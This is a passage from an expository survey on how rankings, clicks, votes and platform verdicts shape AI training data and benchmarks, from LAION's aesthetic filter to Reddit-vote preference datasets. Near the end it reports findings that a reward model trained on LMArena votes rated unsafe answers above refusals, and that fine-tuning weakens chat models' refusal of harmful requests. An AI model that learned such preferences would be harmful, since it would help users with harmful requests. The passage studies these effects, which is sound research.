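Of about 249,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues see a Western bias in this. The type of object must also explain part of the pattern, because Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, had the lowest median score of any department. Most of the low-scoring departments hold many objects such as pots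 and statues, while the highest-scoring one holds paintings.

Stable Diffusion's training set used a cutoff of 5, so these results don't describe it directly. The median Picasso scored 5.51, so most Picassos would have passed. The predictor would still have rejected more than half of the museum's Islamic, Egyptian, and Greek and Roman images, and more than half of WikiArt's abstract paintings. The audit doesn't report how strongly captions about women or men were over-represented at this cutoff.

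Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor measures something closer to photorealism than beauty. This is plausible because about 60% of its training pictures were photographs. But impressionist paintings scored slightly higher than realist ones (medians of 5.89 and 5.87), so it may be more accurate to say that the predictor favors recognizable scenes.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tested the predictor by lightening or darkening only the skin in photographs of 210 real faces. The unaltered photograph usually scored near the top, and changes in either direction lowered the score. Changing the brightness of the rest of the picture had a similar effect. With AI-generated faces, however, scores rose as the skin got darker. An audit that used only generated faces would therefore have found a strong preference for darker skin, which nearly vanished, and slightly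 reversed, in real photographs. The test covers small changes in skin tone, not other differences between pictures of different groups.

### Using the same predictor as the examiner

Researchers also use the LAION predictor to evaluate generated images. One team measured quality as the percentage of a model's images that scored above 6.5. This measure is circular if the model trained on images selected by their predictor scores, because a high score may show only that the model learned to produce the kind of image the predictor scores highly.

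On WikiArt, the median landscape scored 5.87 and the median abstract painting 4.94. If a generator switched from abstract paintings to landscapes, its average score would probably rise, and a researcher who looked only at the score would mistake this bias for better quality.

AI-generated images could strengthen the effect. Baidu's ERNIE Team found in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) that LAION's predictor gives disproportionately high scores to such images, and attributed this to the predictor's training data. Ferbach and colleagues note that the LAION-Aesthetics collections already contain AI-generated images. If developers keep using this predictor to select images from the web, they will tend to include more images made by earlier generators. Ferbach and colleagues analyzed this repeated selection.

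### Why developers still filter

An unfiltered web collection contains blurry thumbnails, advertisements and pictures with meaningless captions. Most users want attractive images, so some selection for appearance makes sense. But the early Stable Diffusion releases don't show how much the aesthetic filter helped, because the filter and extra training were introduced together. The model card attributes the better quality of later versions to the longer training.

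Developers now disclose less about their filters. Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, says only that it trained its 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". It does not specify which ranker did the filtering. Taylor and colleagues found that developers had also used LAION's predictor to select pictures for internal company datasets.

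Baidu has described its method in more detail. For ERNIE-Image, released in April 2026, the company sorted its pictures into 10,000 categories and scored them all with its own aesthetic model. Categories with higher scores got more weight in training, and so did higher-scoring pictures within each category. The team also accounted for each category's size, so common subjects were less able to crowd out rare ones than under a single cutoff. But a rare category whose pictures all score poorly still gets less weight.

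Raters for Baidu's model saw two pictures at a time and chose the more aesthetically pleasing one. Baidu built the model partly because an existing one, ArtiMuse, gave high scores to candid photographs of everyday life, such as those of amateur dance groups in public parks. Baidu counted those scores as errors. If its own model corrects them as intended, ERNIE-Image will have trained on fewer such photographs.

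## What do clicks and ratings measure when a ranking chose what people saw?

Someone who clicks on a search result has usually seen only part of the list, and the search engine's ranking determined which part came first. If a result gets no click, the person may have rejected it or never noticed it. The people who rated pictures for Baidu's aesthetic model, by contrast, saw both pictures before choosing one.

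The simplest account of this is the *position-based model*. It assumes that a person clicks a result only if they see it, which depends on its position, and then judge it worth opening:

P(click) = P(seen at that position) × P(judged worthwhile)

Suppose 1,000 people run the same search. All of them see the first result, and 100 click it. Only 200 (20%) look as far as the fifth result, and 30 click it. The first result gets more clicks, but 15% of the people who saw the fifth clicked it, compared with 10% for the first. Dividing clicks by propensity, the share of people who see a result, gives 100 / 1 = 100 for the first result and 30 / 0.2 = 150 for the fifth, which puts the fifth ahead. A model trained on the raw clicks would learn to rank the worse result first.

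### Weighting clicks by propensity

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applies this division when training a ranker. The ranker learns to place clicked results near the top, and a click counts 1/p times, where p is the result's propensity, the probability that a person sees it. A good result that a fifth of people see gets about a fifth of the clicks it would get if everyone saw it, but each click counts five times, so the effects cancel on average. Results without clicks add nothing to the training objective, so there is no need to guess whether people rejected them or missed them. The method also works for queries that only one person ever typed, because the weight depends on the result's position and not on the query's history.

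The propensities are harder to find. Top results get more clicks partly because people see them and partly because they are better, and ordinary logs don't separate the two reasons. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues had a live search engine for scientific articles swap its top result with the one at a randomly chosen position among the first 21, so they could compare clicks on the same result in different positions. If people click a result 30% of the time in first place and 6% of the time in fifth, the fifth position's propensity is 0.2 times that of the first. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which ranking comes out best. The lowest propensity in the experiment was about 0.12.

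The team then trained two rankers, one with the weights and one without, on about 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days. To compare them, it mixed their results into one list and counted which ranker's results people clicked more. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. It also beat the hand-tuned ranker used to collect the clicks, by 87 to 48 with 83 ties. This was a small test on a specialist site, and it used clicks both to train the rankers and to evaluate them.

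The difference was clearer with simulated clicks, where the researchers knew which documents were relevant. More clicks hardly improved the unweighted ranker, but they brought the weighted one close to the performance of a ranker trained on all the true relevance judgments.

With few clicks to train on, however, the unweighted ranker did better. A click at a position that 1% of people see counts 100 times, so a handful of accidental clicks can dominate the training. Researchers therefore often *clip* the propensities (the estimated chances that people see each position) by setting a minimum value. With a minimum of 0.1, no click counts more than ten times. This leaves some position bias in the data but makes the results steadier. Clipping overestimates small propensities, which did little harm in the simulations, whereas underestimating them could do a lot.

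### Results that nobody saw

Like the inverse weighting described earlier, propensity weighting fails for results that have zero probability of being seen, because they get no clicks to weight.

Suppose a search engine shows at most 100 results and ranks the best page 101st. After a million searches, that page has no clicks, and neither does a worthless page ranked 5,000th, so the click log contains no evidence about which is better. A model trained on the log may still score the best page highly because it resembles pages that people clicked, but that score is based on clicks on those other pages.

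A search engine can get evidence about a page only by showing it to somebody. Displaying pages at random does this, but it also gives users worse results, so a search engine has reason to limit it. Random display also usually covers only some of the available pages. According to Joachims and colleagues, a first-stage ranker in a typical system picks a few hundred documents per query and passes only those to the trained ranker.

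### What correction can be proved to do

People may also click the top result because they trust the search engine, whatever the result itself looks like. Newer methods allow for this *trust bias* with a second term:

P(click) = α × R + β

R is the result's relevance, the probability that a person would prefer it, and α and β depend only on how the engine displays the result. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.1 for the first position, a click rate of 50% implies a relevance of (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.5.

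Nearly all published methods for correcting clicks turn each click or non-click into a number and average the results. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, proved that because only two numbers are possible, this approach can recover the true relevance of every item only if the relation between relevance and clicks is a straight line, whatever numbers are chosen.

The relationship between relevance and click rate can easily be curved. Suppose a person reads the whole list and picks one result, with each result's chance proportional to its relevance. If the other results' relevance adds up to 0.01, a result with relevance 0.1 gets 0.1 / 0.11 = 91% of the clicks, and one with relevance 1 gets 99%. A tenfold difference in relevance changes the click rate by only eight percentage points, and correcting for this would require knowing the result's relevance in advance. The problem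 doesn't arise when a person reads down the list and stops at the first good result, because their chance of reaching a result depends only on the results above it.

The theorem is about exact relevance values, which ranking may not require. In the example, the better result still gets more clicks, so a ranker could order the two correctly.

Another approach, *click modeling*, estimates people's behavior and the results' relevance together by finding the values that best fit the log. The theorem doesn't cover it, but Oosterhuis found that its guarantees are weak because several sets of values may fit equally well. For example, if a result always appears fifth and 3% of searchers click it, perhaps 20% saw it and 15% of those liked it, or 30% saw it and 10% of those liked it.

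### The test on Baidu's clicks

Researchers had tested most of these methods on simulated clicks until Baidu released a large log from its own search engine. The dataset, Baidu-ULTR, covers more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022. It also includes expert relevance grades for nearly 400,000 query-document pairs, so researchers can train on the clicks and test on the grades. The dataset's creators ran the first tests and found that four correction methods did no better overall than a model trained on raw clicks.

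*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to distrust those tests. A random ordering of the test documents scored higher than every model tested, and more than 20% of the documents were copies of two texts, one of which was only a dash. Hager and colleagues cleaned the data and trained new models, including six language models from scratch. The table shows those six models' scores against the expert grades, on a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. A random order scores about 6.7.

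| What the model learns from | Raw clicks | Clicks weighted by propensity | Position bias learned during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| All results on a page, compared with one another | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

The best model used raw clicks. Correcting the clicks helped in only one case, and comparing the results on a page mattered much more. When the team trained smaller models on fixed features, the corrections helped slightly at best. BM25, a decades-old formula that matches the words in a query to those in a document, ranked the documents better than any of the click-trained models.

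The corrections improved predictions of what people would click. Position bias was clearly present, since four ways of measuring it gave similar results. So the corrections seem to have captured the bias without matching the experts' grades any better.

Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. Annotators may value different documents than searchers do. Baidu's ranker may already have been so good that clicks on its results added little, and the models that ranked best did tend to agree with Baidu's original order. The training clicks also came only from top-ten results, while the graded documents came from the top 1,000, so a model trained on those clicks had few examples of the poor documents it must rank low in the graded set. The study can't show which explanation matters most, and it corrected only for position.

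Other papers using the same data model behavior in more detail. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) uses features of the whole results page, such as each result's height and whether it contains a video. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) also estimates how likely people are to click anything for a given query, since someone may see several good results and open only one. It reports better rankings than earlier correction methods. But its training data consisted of about 485,000 sessions that each had at least ten results and at least one click, while more than half of the sessions in Hager and colleagues' sample had no click, so it doesn't show that the gain extends to ordinary traffic.

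### Annotators also depend on a ranker

Hiring experts removes position bias only if they see all the relevant documents, and reviewing them all is impossible when a collection contains millions. Baidu's experts graded documents that its search system had already placed among the top 1,000 candidates.

Builders of test collections have long used *pooling*, in which annotators judge the combined top results from several search systems for each query. Documents outside this pool usually count as irrelevant. Joachims and colleagues call the resulting error pooling bias. If a new system finds an excellent document that none of the earlier systems retrieved, that document counts as a mistake, so the test favors systems that resemble those used to build the pool.

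Joachims and colleagues suggest randomly choosing which documents to judge, using probabilities set by the system's designers. Because these probabilities are known, weighting can make the scores correct on average, as long as every document has some chance of being chosen.

Pooling at least combines several rankers, whereas MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset widely used to train search models, began with one. Microsoft took real questions from Bing's logs, and Bing retrieved about ten passages for each. Annotators wrote an answer and marked the passages they had used. The version for training search models has about 8.8 million passages, but a typical question has only one marked as relevant, and annotators saw almost none of the others for that question.

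A search model learns to score the passage marked as answering a question above other passages, called *negatives*. Random negatives are too easy, since a passage about gardening plainly doesn't answer a question about tax. Developers therefore add *hard negatives*, which are unmarked passages that an existing search model ranks highly. But these are also the unmarked passages most likely to answer the question. If one does, it is a *false negative*, a labeling error that trains the model to score a correct answer too low.

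In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2021) examined highly ranked but unmarked passages in MS MARCO by hand and found that about 70% were relevant. Training their model to treat such passages as irrelevant ("hard negatives") without checking them lowered its score from 33.3 to 26.0, on a measure of how near the top it ranked the marked passage. When they used a slower, more accurate model to discard negatives that looked relevant, the score rose to 36.4.

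That repair adds a third ranker. Bing selected the passages people could mark, a search model selected the hard negatives, and another model, itself trained on MS MARCO's labels, filtered them. The score also treats unmarked passages as wrong, so a model loses points when it ranks a better but unmarked passage first.

### Ratings in recommender systems

Even star ratings, which look like more deliberate judgments than clicks, often depend on what a recommender displayed, because people mostly rate things they have come across. Some of the most widely used rating datasets come from MovieLens, a site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota that recommends films to its users and collects their ratings. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, found that the site's recommendations strongly affect which films people go on to rate. A new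 recommender that predicts those ratings well may partly be predicting what the old one displayed.

An experiment on Yahoo's music service shows how much missing ratings can differ from the ones people give. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) compared ratings given in ordinary use with ratings from 5,400 listeners who each rated ten songs chosen at random from a set of 1,000. The random songs received far more low ratings, so people in ordinary use had mostly rated songs they were likely to enjoy. The comparison can't separate the effect of the listeners' choices from that of the service's, because both affected what people heard and rated.

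If the system then trains on the ratings it helped to produce, the effects of a few unlucky early ratings can become permanent. Suppose a recommender shows each new film to five people and afterward always shows the film with the highest share of likes. An established film has a long record of 60% likes. A new film would please 80% of viewers, but by bad luck only two of its first five like it. Its 40% record is below the established film's, so the recommender never shows it again. Of 1,000 equally good new films, about 58 would get two or fewer likes from their first five viewers and be dropped in the same way.

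After a million more recommendations, those films still have five ratings each. A dataset built from the system would record them as worse than the established film, and a model trained on it would also rate them lower. If the recommender showed each rejected film to 100 more people, about 80 would like it, raising its approval rate to around 78%, above the established film's.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated many users of recommenders that repeatedly retrained on choices their own recommendations had influenced. The users' behavior became more alike than their tastes justified, and they got no more value from what they consumed. The researchers chose the simulated users' habits, so the study shows that this feedback loop can have these effects but doesn't measure how strong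 they are on a real platform.

Propensity weighting can reduce the problem, and Joachims and colleagues note that it also applies to star ratings. Weighting is somewhat easier for ratings because the data show which items a person rated, whereas a missing click may mean that the person didn't see the item or that they saw it and chose not to click. But propensities for ratings also depend on what people choose to seek out, and a developer who downloads a published file of ratings usually has no record of what the site displayed.

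### Google's clicks as training data for its rivals

The US District Court for the District of Columbia has ordered Google to share clicks made under its ranking so that others can build search engines. In August 2024, the court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets out what Google must share. It took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years unless the court changes the term.

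Google must provide two kinds of data at marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of supplying them:

- **Index data.** For every page in its web search index, Google must give the address, the times it first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score, a flag for the type of device, and a note of which pages are duplicates.
- **User data.** Google must share the US user data behind two of its systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. It must do so at least twice, and the court will set the exact number.

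The order excludes algorithms, ranking signals and finished language models. Only a "Qualified Competitor" can get the data. Such a company must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. Building a chatbot isn't enough to qualify, but an AI company that does qualify may use the data to serve users through a chatbot as well as a search engine.

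Competitors can also license Google's ranked results for their own users' searches. In the first year, licensed results can cover up to 40% of a competitor's US queries, and the cap then falls over five years. The license covers only queries from human users, so a competitor can't send Google machine-written queries and train on the results.

Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their notices on February 3, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). In May, the judge refused to suspend the data sharing during the appeals because the sharing was still months away, MLex (2026) reported. Google can ask again, and the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access. The two sides have asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as December 9, according to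 Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google also objects that the enforcers' plans for carrying out the judgment go beyond what the court intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

The European Union went further in July 2026, when the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymized ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines from January 2027 (Davison, 2026, *Europe requires Google to share data*). AI chatbots can get the data too, with new records every day and access for five years (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Google has appealed, arguing that the order would expose people's private searches without enough anonymization (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

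A rival would gain most from Google's click data on rare queries, for which a small search engine has almost no clicks of its own. In 2010, Bing appeared to pick up results that Google had planted for such queries. But the clicks would show only what people chose from Google's lists. To correct for position, the rival needs to know where each result appeared and, ideally, whether people saw it. The European order explicitly covers rankings and views. The US judgment doesn't list the fields in the user data, and privacy protections may remove some of them. But it requires Google to describe what each dataset contains and how it sampled and anonymized the data, so a rival should at least be able to tell what is missing.

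Even complete logs would contain little deliberate randomness. The same page may appear third one day and sixth the next, and researchers can use such changes to estimate propensities, as Hager and colleagues did with Baidu's data. But a search engine usually moves a page for a reason, perhaps new information about the page or the person searching. Without the ranking signals, a rival can't see that reason and may mistake its effect on clicks for an effect of position. The US judgment doesn't require Google to shuffle its results to make the clicks more informative.

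A rival that trains on this data will probably rank pages more like Google does. At first, that may be what it wants, since Google's results are hard to match. To go beyond them, it could use the index data, which lists pages that Google's users may never have seen. It could crawl those pages and show some to its own users. But if it first discards pages with high spam scores, its selection will depend on another of Google's rankers.

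## What is learned when a platform's votes or verdicts serve as ground truth?

A spam score like Google's is one company's verdict on a page. Researchers who can't check every item sometimes treat such verdicts as *ground truth*, the correct answers for training and testing a model. For more than a decade, research on fake reviews has relied on the decisions of Yelp, a site where customers review local businesses.

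### Yelp's filter as the answer key

Yelp runs software that moves suspicious reviews to a separate list. Anyone can read the list, but the method is a trade secret. For *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) collected about 64,000 reviews of hotels and restaurants in the Chicago area. They called the 14% that Yelp had filtered "fake" and the rest "non-fake". Then they trained classifiers on equal numbers of each to tell the two apart.

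A classifier given only the text of restaurant reviews agreed with Yelp's filter on 67.8% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the reviewers' behavior, such as how many reviews they had posted in one day and how similar those reviews were, raised agreement to 86.1%. These figures measure only agreement with the filter, because nobody had independently determined which reviews were fake. If 20 of every 100 filtered reviews were honest, a perfect detector of fakes would score 80% on those 100 reviews, while an exact copy of Yelp's filter would score 100%.

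Mukherjee and colleagues argue that Yelp's review filter does at least a reasonable job. Three quarters of the people with filtered reviews had posted six or more reviews in a single day, whereas 90% of other reviewers had never posted more than three. That is good evidence that the filter doesn't pick reviews at random. But the team also suspects that the filter uses reviewers' behavior, and if it does, filtered reviewers would behave unusually whether or not their reviews were fake. They also argue that Yelp would not have kept an ineffective filter for years. But Yelp admitted that the filter caught some honest reviews, and kept it because having no filter seemed far worse. The filter could therefore be useful to Yelp even if its verdicts are a poor ground truth.

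Another team had paid 400 online workers a dollar each to praise a hotel, so these reviews were known to be fake. A classifier could identify them by their wording with about 90% accuracy. But when Mukherjee and colleagues trained a classifier on the paid reviews and tested it on Yelp's, its labels matched the filter's only 53% to 55% of the time. They concluded that paid amateurs write differently from real spammers, though errors in Yelp's labels could also have contributed.

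Nobody knows how many reviews are fake. *Reviews in motion* (2022), a study of Yelp's decisions over time, cites one estimate of 2–6% across six platforms and others of 50–70%. It also reports that Yelp filters about a quarter of its reviews. If 6% of Yelp's reviews were fake, at least three quarters of the filtered ones would be genuine. If half were fake, at least a third of the reviews still displayed would be fake. Yelp may also change its decisions after researchers collect them, as *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (2023) warns about its own data.

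Yelp's filtering decisions became the labels of three standard datasets: YelpChi for Chicago, YelpNYC for New York City, and YelpZip for parts of five northeastern states. *NetSpam* (2017) called such labels "near ground-truth". *Opinion Spam Detection* (2022) extended them from reviews to people, labeling anyone with at least one filtered review a spammer. Under that rule, if the filter caught 5% of honest reviews at random, an honest person who had written 20 reviews would have a 64% chance of being labeled a spammer.

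Researchers still use these labels. *TRAVELFRAUDBENCH* (2026) lists YelpChi among the most common benchmarks for methods that detect fraud from the links between accounts or reviews. Some papers, such as *Let Relations Speak* (2026), state where the labels come from. The dataset description in *Detect by Yourself* (2026) mentions only "fraudulent or spam reviews vs. benign reviews".

Without that caveat, readers can mistake a fact about Yelp's filter for a fact about fraud. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) measured how well each YelpChi review fitted in with the reviews linked to it. Filtered reviews fitted in slightly better than the others (0.306 compared with 0.293). The paper takes this as a sign that coordinated fraud rings can keep linked reviews consistent with one another. But the filter may just be more likely to catch reviews that resemble the ones linked to them.

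### Amazon shoppers as fraud investigators

A companion benchmark of people who reviewed musical instruments on Amazon uses shoppers' votes on whether a review was helpful, in place of a company's verdict. According to *Cross-Domain Graph Anomaly Detection via Test-Time Training with Homophily-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), reviewers count as benign if more than 80% of their votes are "helpful" and as fraudulent if fewer than 20% are.

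This rule labels an honest guitarist a fraud if nine of ten voters find their criticism of a popular amplifier unhelpful, and labels a skilled faker benign if nine of ten find the fake reviews helpful. It assigns no label to reviewers with between 20% and 80% helpful votes, so a test built on it omits the reviewers about whom shoppers disagreed most. A model that does well on this test has learned to predict which reviewers other shoppers find helpful, which may or may not have much to do with fraud.

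### How one early vote changes the final score

Votes combine many people's judgments, but those judgments aren't independent if people see the current score before they vote. Muchnik and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias*, using a news site that worked much like Reddit. Over five months, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. An artificial upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

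Lucky comments therefore tend to stay overrated, while unlucky ones recover. A comment that would have finished with 8 points might finish with 10 and overtake a better one with 9. Sean Taylor's blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), described the result as path dependence, meaning that the final rating depends partly on the order in which votes arrived.

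A site that sorts comments by score can amplify an early vote even if nobody looks at the scores. Suppose two comments are equally good, and one in ten people who see either of them upvotes it. Every reader sees the top comment, but only 40% scroll to the second. If a stray early vote puts one comment on top, then after 1,000 readers it will have about 101 votes and the other about 40. The sort order accounts for 60 of the 61 votes between them.

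Sinan Aral, who also worked on the experiment, didn't think sites should give up on votes. In *Views you can use?* (2013), he said sites need "solid science under the hood" to make their ratings fair and harder to manipulate.

### Turning votes into preference data

Votes helped determine which web pages went into GPT-2's training data. Developers can also use votes to teach a model which of two answers is better. They pair two answers to the same question and mark the one with the higher vote score as preferred. A *reward model* learns from many such pairs to score new answers, and developers can use its scores to train a chatbot.

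Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, released about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums on subjects from cooking to law. Earlier comments tend to score higher because more people see them. The team therefore kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score, which it must have earned despite its late start. (One line of the documentation gives the opposite order, but a field in the data records how many seconds after the losing comment the winning one appeared.)

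This rule removes the advantage of posting first, but not the other effects of visibility. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit shows scores publicly and that a high score attracts more votes, citing Muchnik's experiment. A later comment that gets a few lucky votes can overtake an equally good earlier one, and the pair then enters the dataset as evidence that people preferred the later comment.

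The rule also skews SHP against the first comment in a thread, which has no earlier comment to beat and so can appear only as the loser. If the first comment was the best and users voted it to the top, the dataset contains no record of its success. Quick first answers may differ in style from later ones, and a reward model could learn to give that style lower scores.

Reddit's rankings also helped choose the questions. The team started from each forum's 1,000 top-scoring posts and used Reddit's search to find the 25 posts most similar to each, which gave up to 7,500 posts per forum.

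Later work offers partial remedies. *VPO* (2024) uses the number of votes on each side, so a narrow win can count for less than a landslide. This reduces the influence of chance, but it still treats a vote that followed the crowd as independent. For jokes, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) merges reposts of the same joke and uses their average score. Averaging should reduce the effect of luck in a single posting, but not the effect of the regular voters' tastes.

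Ethayarajh and colleagues' best model picked the winning comment in 72.8% of SHP's test pairs. As with Yelp, this figure measures agreement with the platform. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes an SHP pair in which someone asked academics about their hobbies. One answer listed cycling, hiking, drawing, photography and fashion. The other was "Climbing, pottery, knitting, alcohol. Not necessarily in that order." Reddit's votes favored the joke, but five of seven people who later judged the pair chose the plain answer. SHP's test would mark a reward model wrong for making the same choice as those five people. The paper presents the pair as a contested case, so it doesn't show how often later judges disagree with the votes.

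### The case for using votes

Unpaid users cast millions of votes, while developers may have only a few thousand careful human comparisons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used votes to help a model learn more from such small sets. Before fine-tuning the model on human comparisons, they trained it on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that reverted suspected vandalism, so they relied on an editor's verdict instead of votes.

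With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra stage clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters, but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller. Training the model to recognize each text as good or bad worked better than training it on the forums' rankings directly. Askell and colleagues suspect that models often have to "unlearn" those rankings during fine-tuning. If so, a forum's preferences carry over into the model and can interfere with fine-tuning. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that Anthropic selected its Reddit pairs by a different method from SHP's and didn't publish them, so outsiders can't check how much posting time shaped those pairs.

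In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea on a larger scale at Alibaba, training models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They gave an answer one extra vote if the asker accepted it, but described no control for posting time. The table shows how often their largest model picked the better answer after fine-tuning, with and without the earlier training on votes.

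| Pairs used for fine-tuning | Code, without → with votes | Math, without → with votes | Spotting flawed answers, without → with votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 7,000 | 60.8% → 69.3% | 72.8% → 77.7% | 83.1% → 89.8% |
| About 100,000 | 67.3% → 70.2% | 73.7% → 77.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% |
| About 800,000 | 72.2% → 73.5% | 87.8% → 86.2% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

Votes helped most where other data was scarce. When the company used a reward model trained on votes to train a chatbot, the chatbot also improved, scoring 64.5 on an internal coding test, up from 56.6.

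Even narrow wins were informative. Across five benchmarks, models trained on pairs one or two votes apart averaged 70.3%, while models trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart averaged 70.7%. If luck had decided most of the narrow wins, the first group should have done much worse, so the result is good evidence that the votes were not mostly random noise. It is weaker evidence about systematic effects, since visibility could favor the same kinds of answer in both groups.

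The platform mattered more than the winning margin. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a model trained on Stack Exchange predicted chatbot users' choices 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics forum reached 62.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute Stack Exchange's advantage to stricter quality control. Its voters may also reward correctness, which is useful on almost any subject.

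Cleaning the votes with another model is an uncertain fix. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs where an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. This greatly improved the results for Quora but hardly changed those for Stack Exchange. They then trained a model only on pairs where the two disagreed, and it learned nearly the opposite preferences, picking the better answer in only 16% to 20% of cases on one benchmark. They concluded that such cleaning may mainly teach the new model the old one's preferences.

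### What vote-trained reward models favor

On Stack Exchange, longer answers tend to get more votes, perhaps because their writers put in more effort. Wang and colleagues found that their models relied on length even more than the voters did. Early in training, a model picked the answer with more votes 82% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. More data and larger models narrowed this gap. A small model trained on few votes is therefore likely to exaggerate the voters' preference for longer answers, as the image classifier described earlier exaggerated how often cooks were women.

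As the largest model trained on more votes, its scores on code, mathematics and spotting flawed answers kept rising, but its predictions of people's more subjective choices soon stopped improving. Wang and colleagues suggest that Stack Exchange voters' preferences may conflict with those of other judges, for example on whether an answer should be concise.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared such tastes across seven preference datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers. The researchers trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired answers and had a language model describe each one. They estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

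In SHP's Reddit data, responses that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance were 10 percentage points more likely to win. Definitive answers had an 8-point advantage, and slang had a 7-point advantage. Jokes were a slight advantage on Reddit but a disadvantage in Anthropic's dataset of paid annotators' choices. These are correlations, so they don't prove that slang itself won votes, but a reward model can learn a correlation whatever its cause.

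The largest effect in the study's vote data came from LMArena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. Many of the refused requests were harmful, and the other answer often complied. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that LMArena votes did little to encourage less harmful answers, unlike votes in two other datasets. The propensity weighting that researchers use for clicks would not help here, because the voters saw both answers.

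Movva and colleagues then trained a reward model on LMArena's votes. It scored 8.9% on a safety test where random guessing scores 25%, so it had learned to rate unsafe answers above safe ones. When the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that most clearly showed the preference against refusals, the score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests. To overrule the voters on those pairs, the researchers had to decide what a good answer was.

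LMArena's votes also serve as ground truth for ranking finished chatbots. When Movva and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to that ranking, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on its rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

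## Does training on highly engaging posts change a model's values?

A model trained on a social network's most-liked posts will learn to write more like them, but it may not give different advice or agree to different requests, because people who like a post aren't judging how a chatbot should behave. LMArena's voters, by contrast, judged chatbots' answers, so a reward model trained on their votes learned fairly directly which answers to favor.

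### What would count as a learned value?

Here, a *learned value* means a change in what a model recommends, refuses or endorses. The change must appear consistently across different tasks, and a new style or a lost skill must not be enough to explain it. The model in the outrage-post example expressed outrage more often, which by itself is a writing habit rather than a learned value.

Suppose a landlord asks a model trained on angry political posts whether to tell a new tenant about damp in the bedroom. If the model understands the question and advises hiding the damp, and it also advises a car dealer to hide a fault and picks the deceptive option on a multiple-choice test, it seems to have learned a value. Answering yes in capital letters would instead show a change in style, and answering no because it misread the question would show a lost skill.

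A model's style can change a lot without a change in its values. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) tested a model's replies to 128 toxic messages. None of the replies counted as toxic before the model was fine-tuned on Reddit data, but every version fine-tuned on that data produced some that did. The model may simply have picked up the forum's tone.

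If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after training on popular posts, the same amount of other text might have had the same effect. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, but further training on ordinary data can make them less likely to refuse. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), models gave more toxic responses to harmful requests after fine-tuning on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers.

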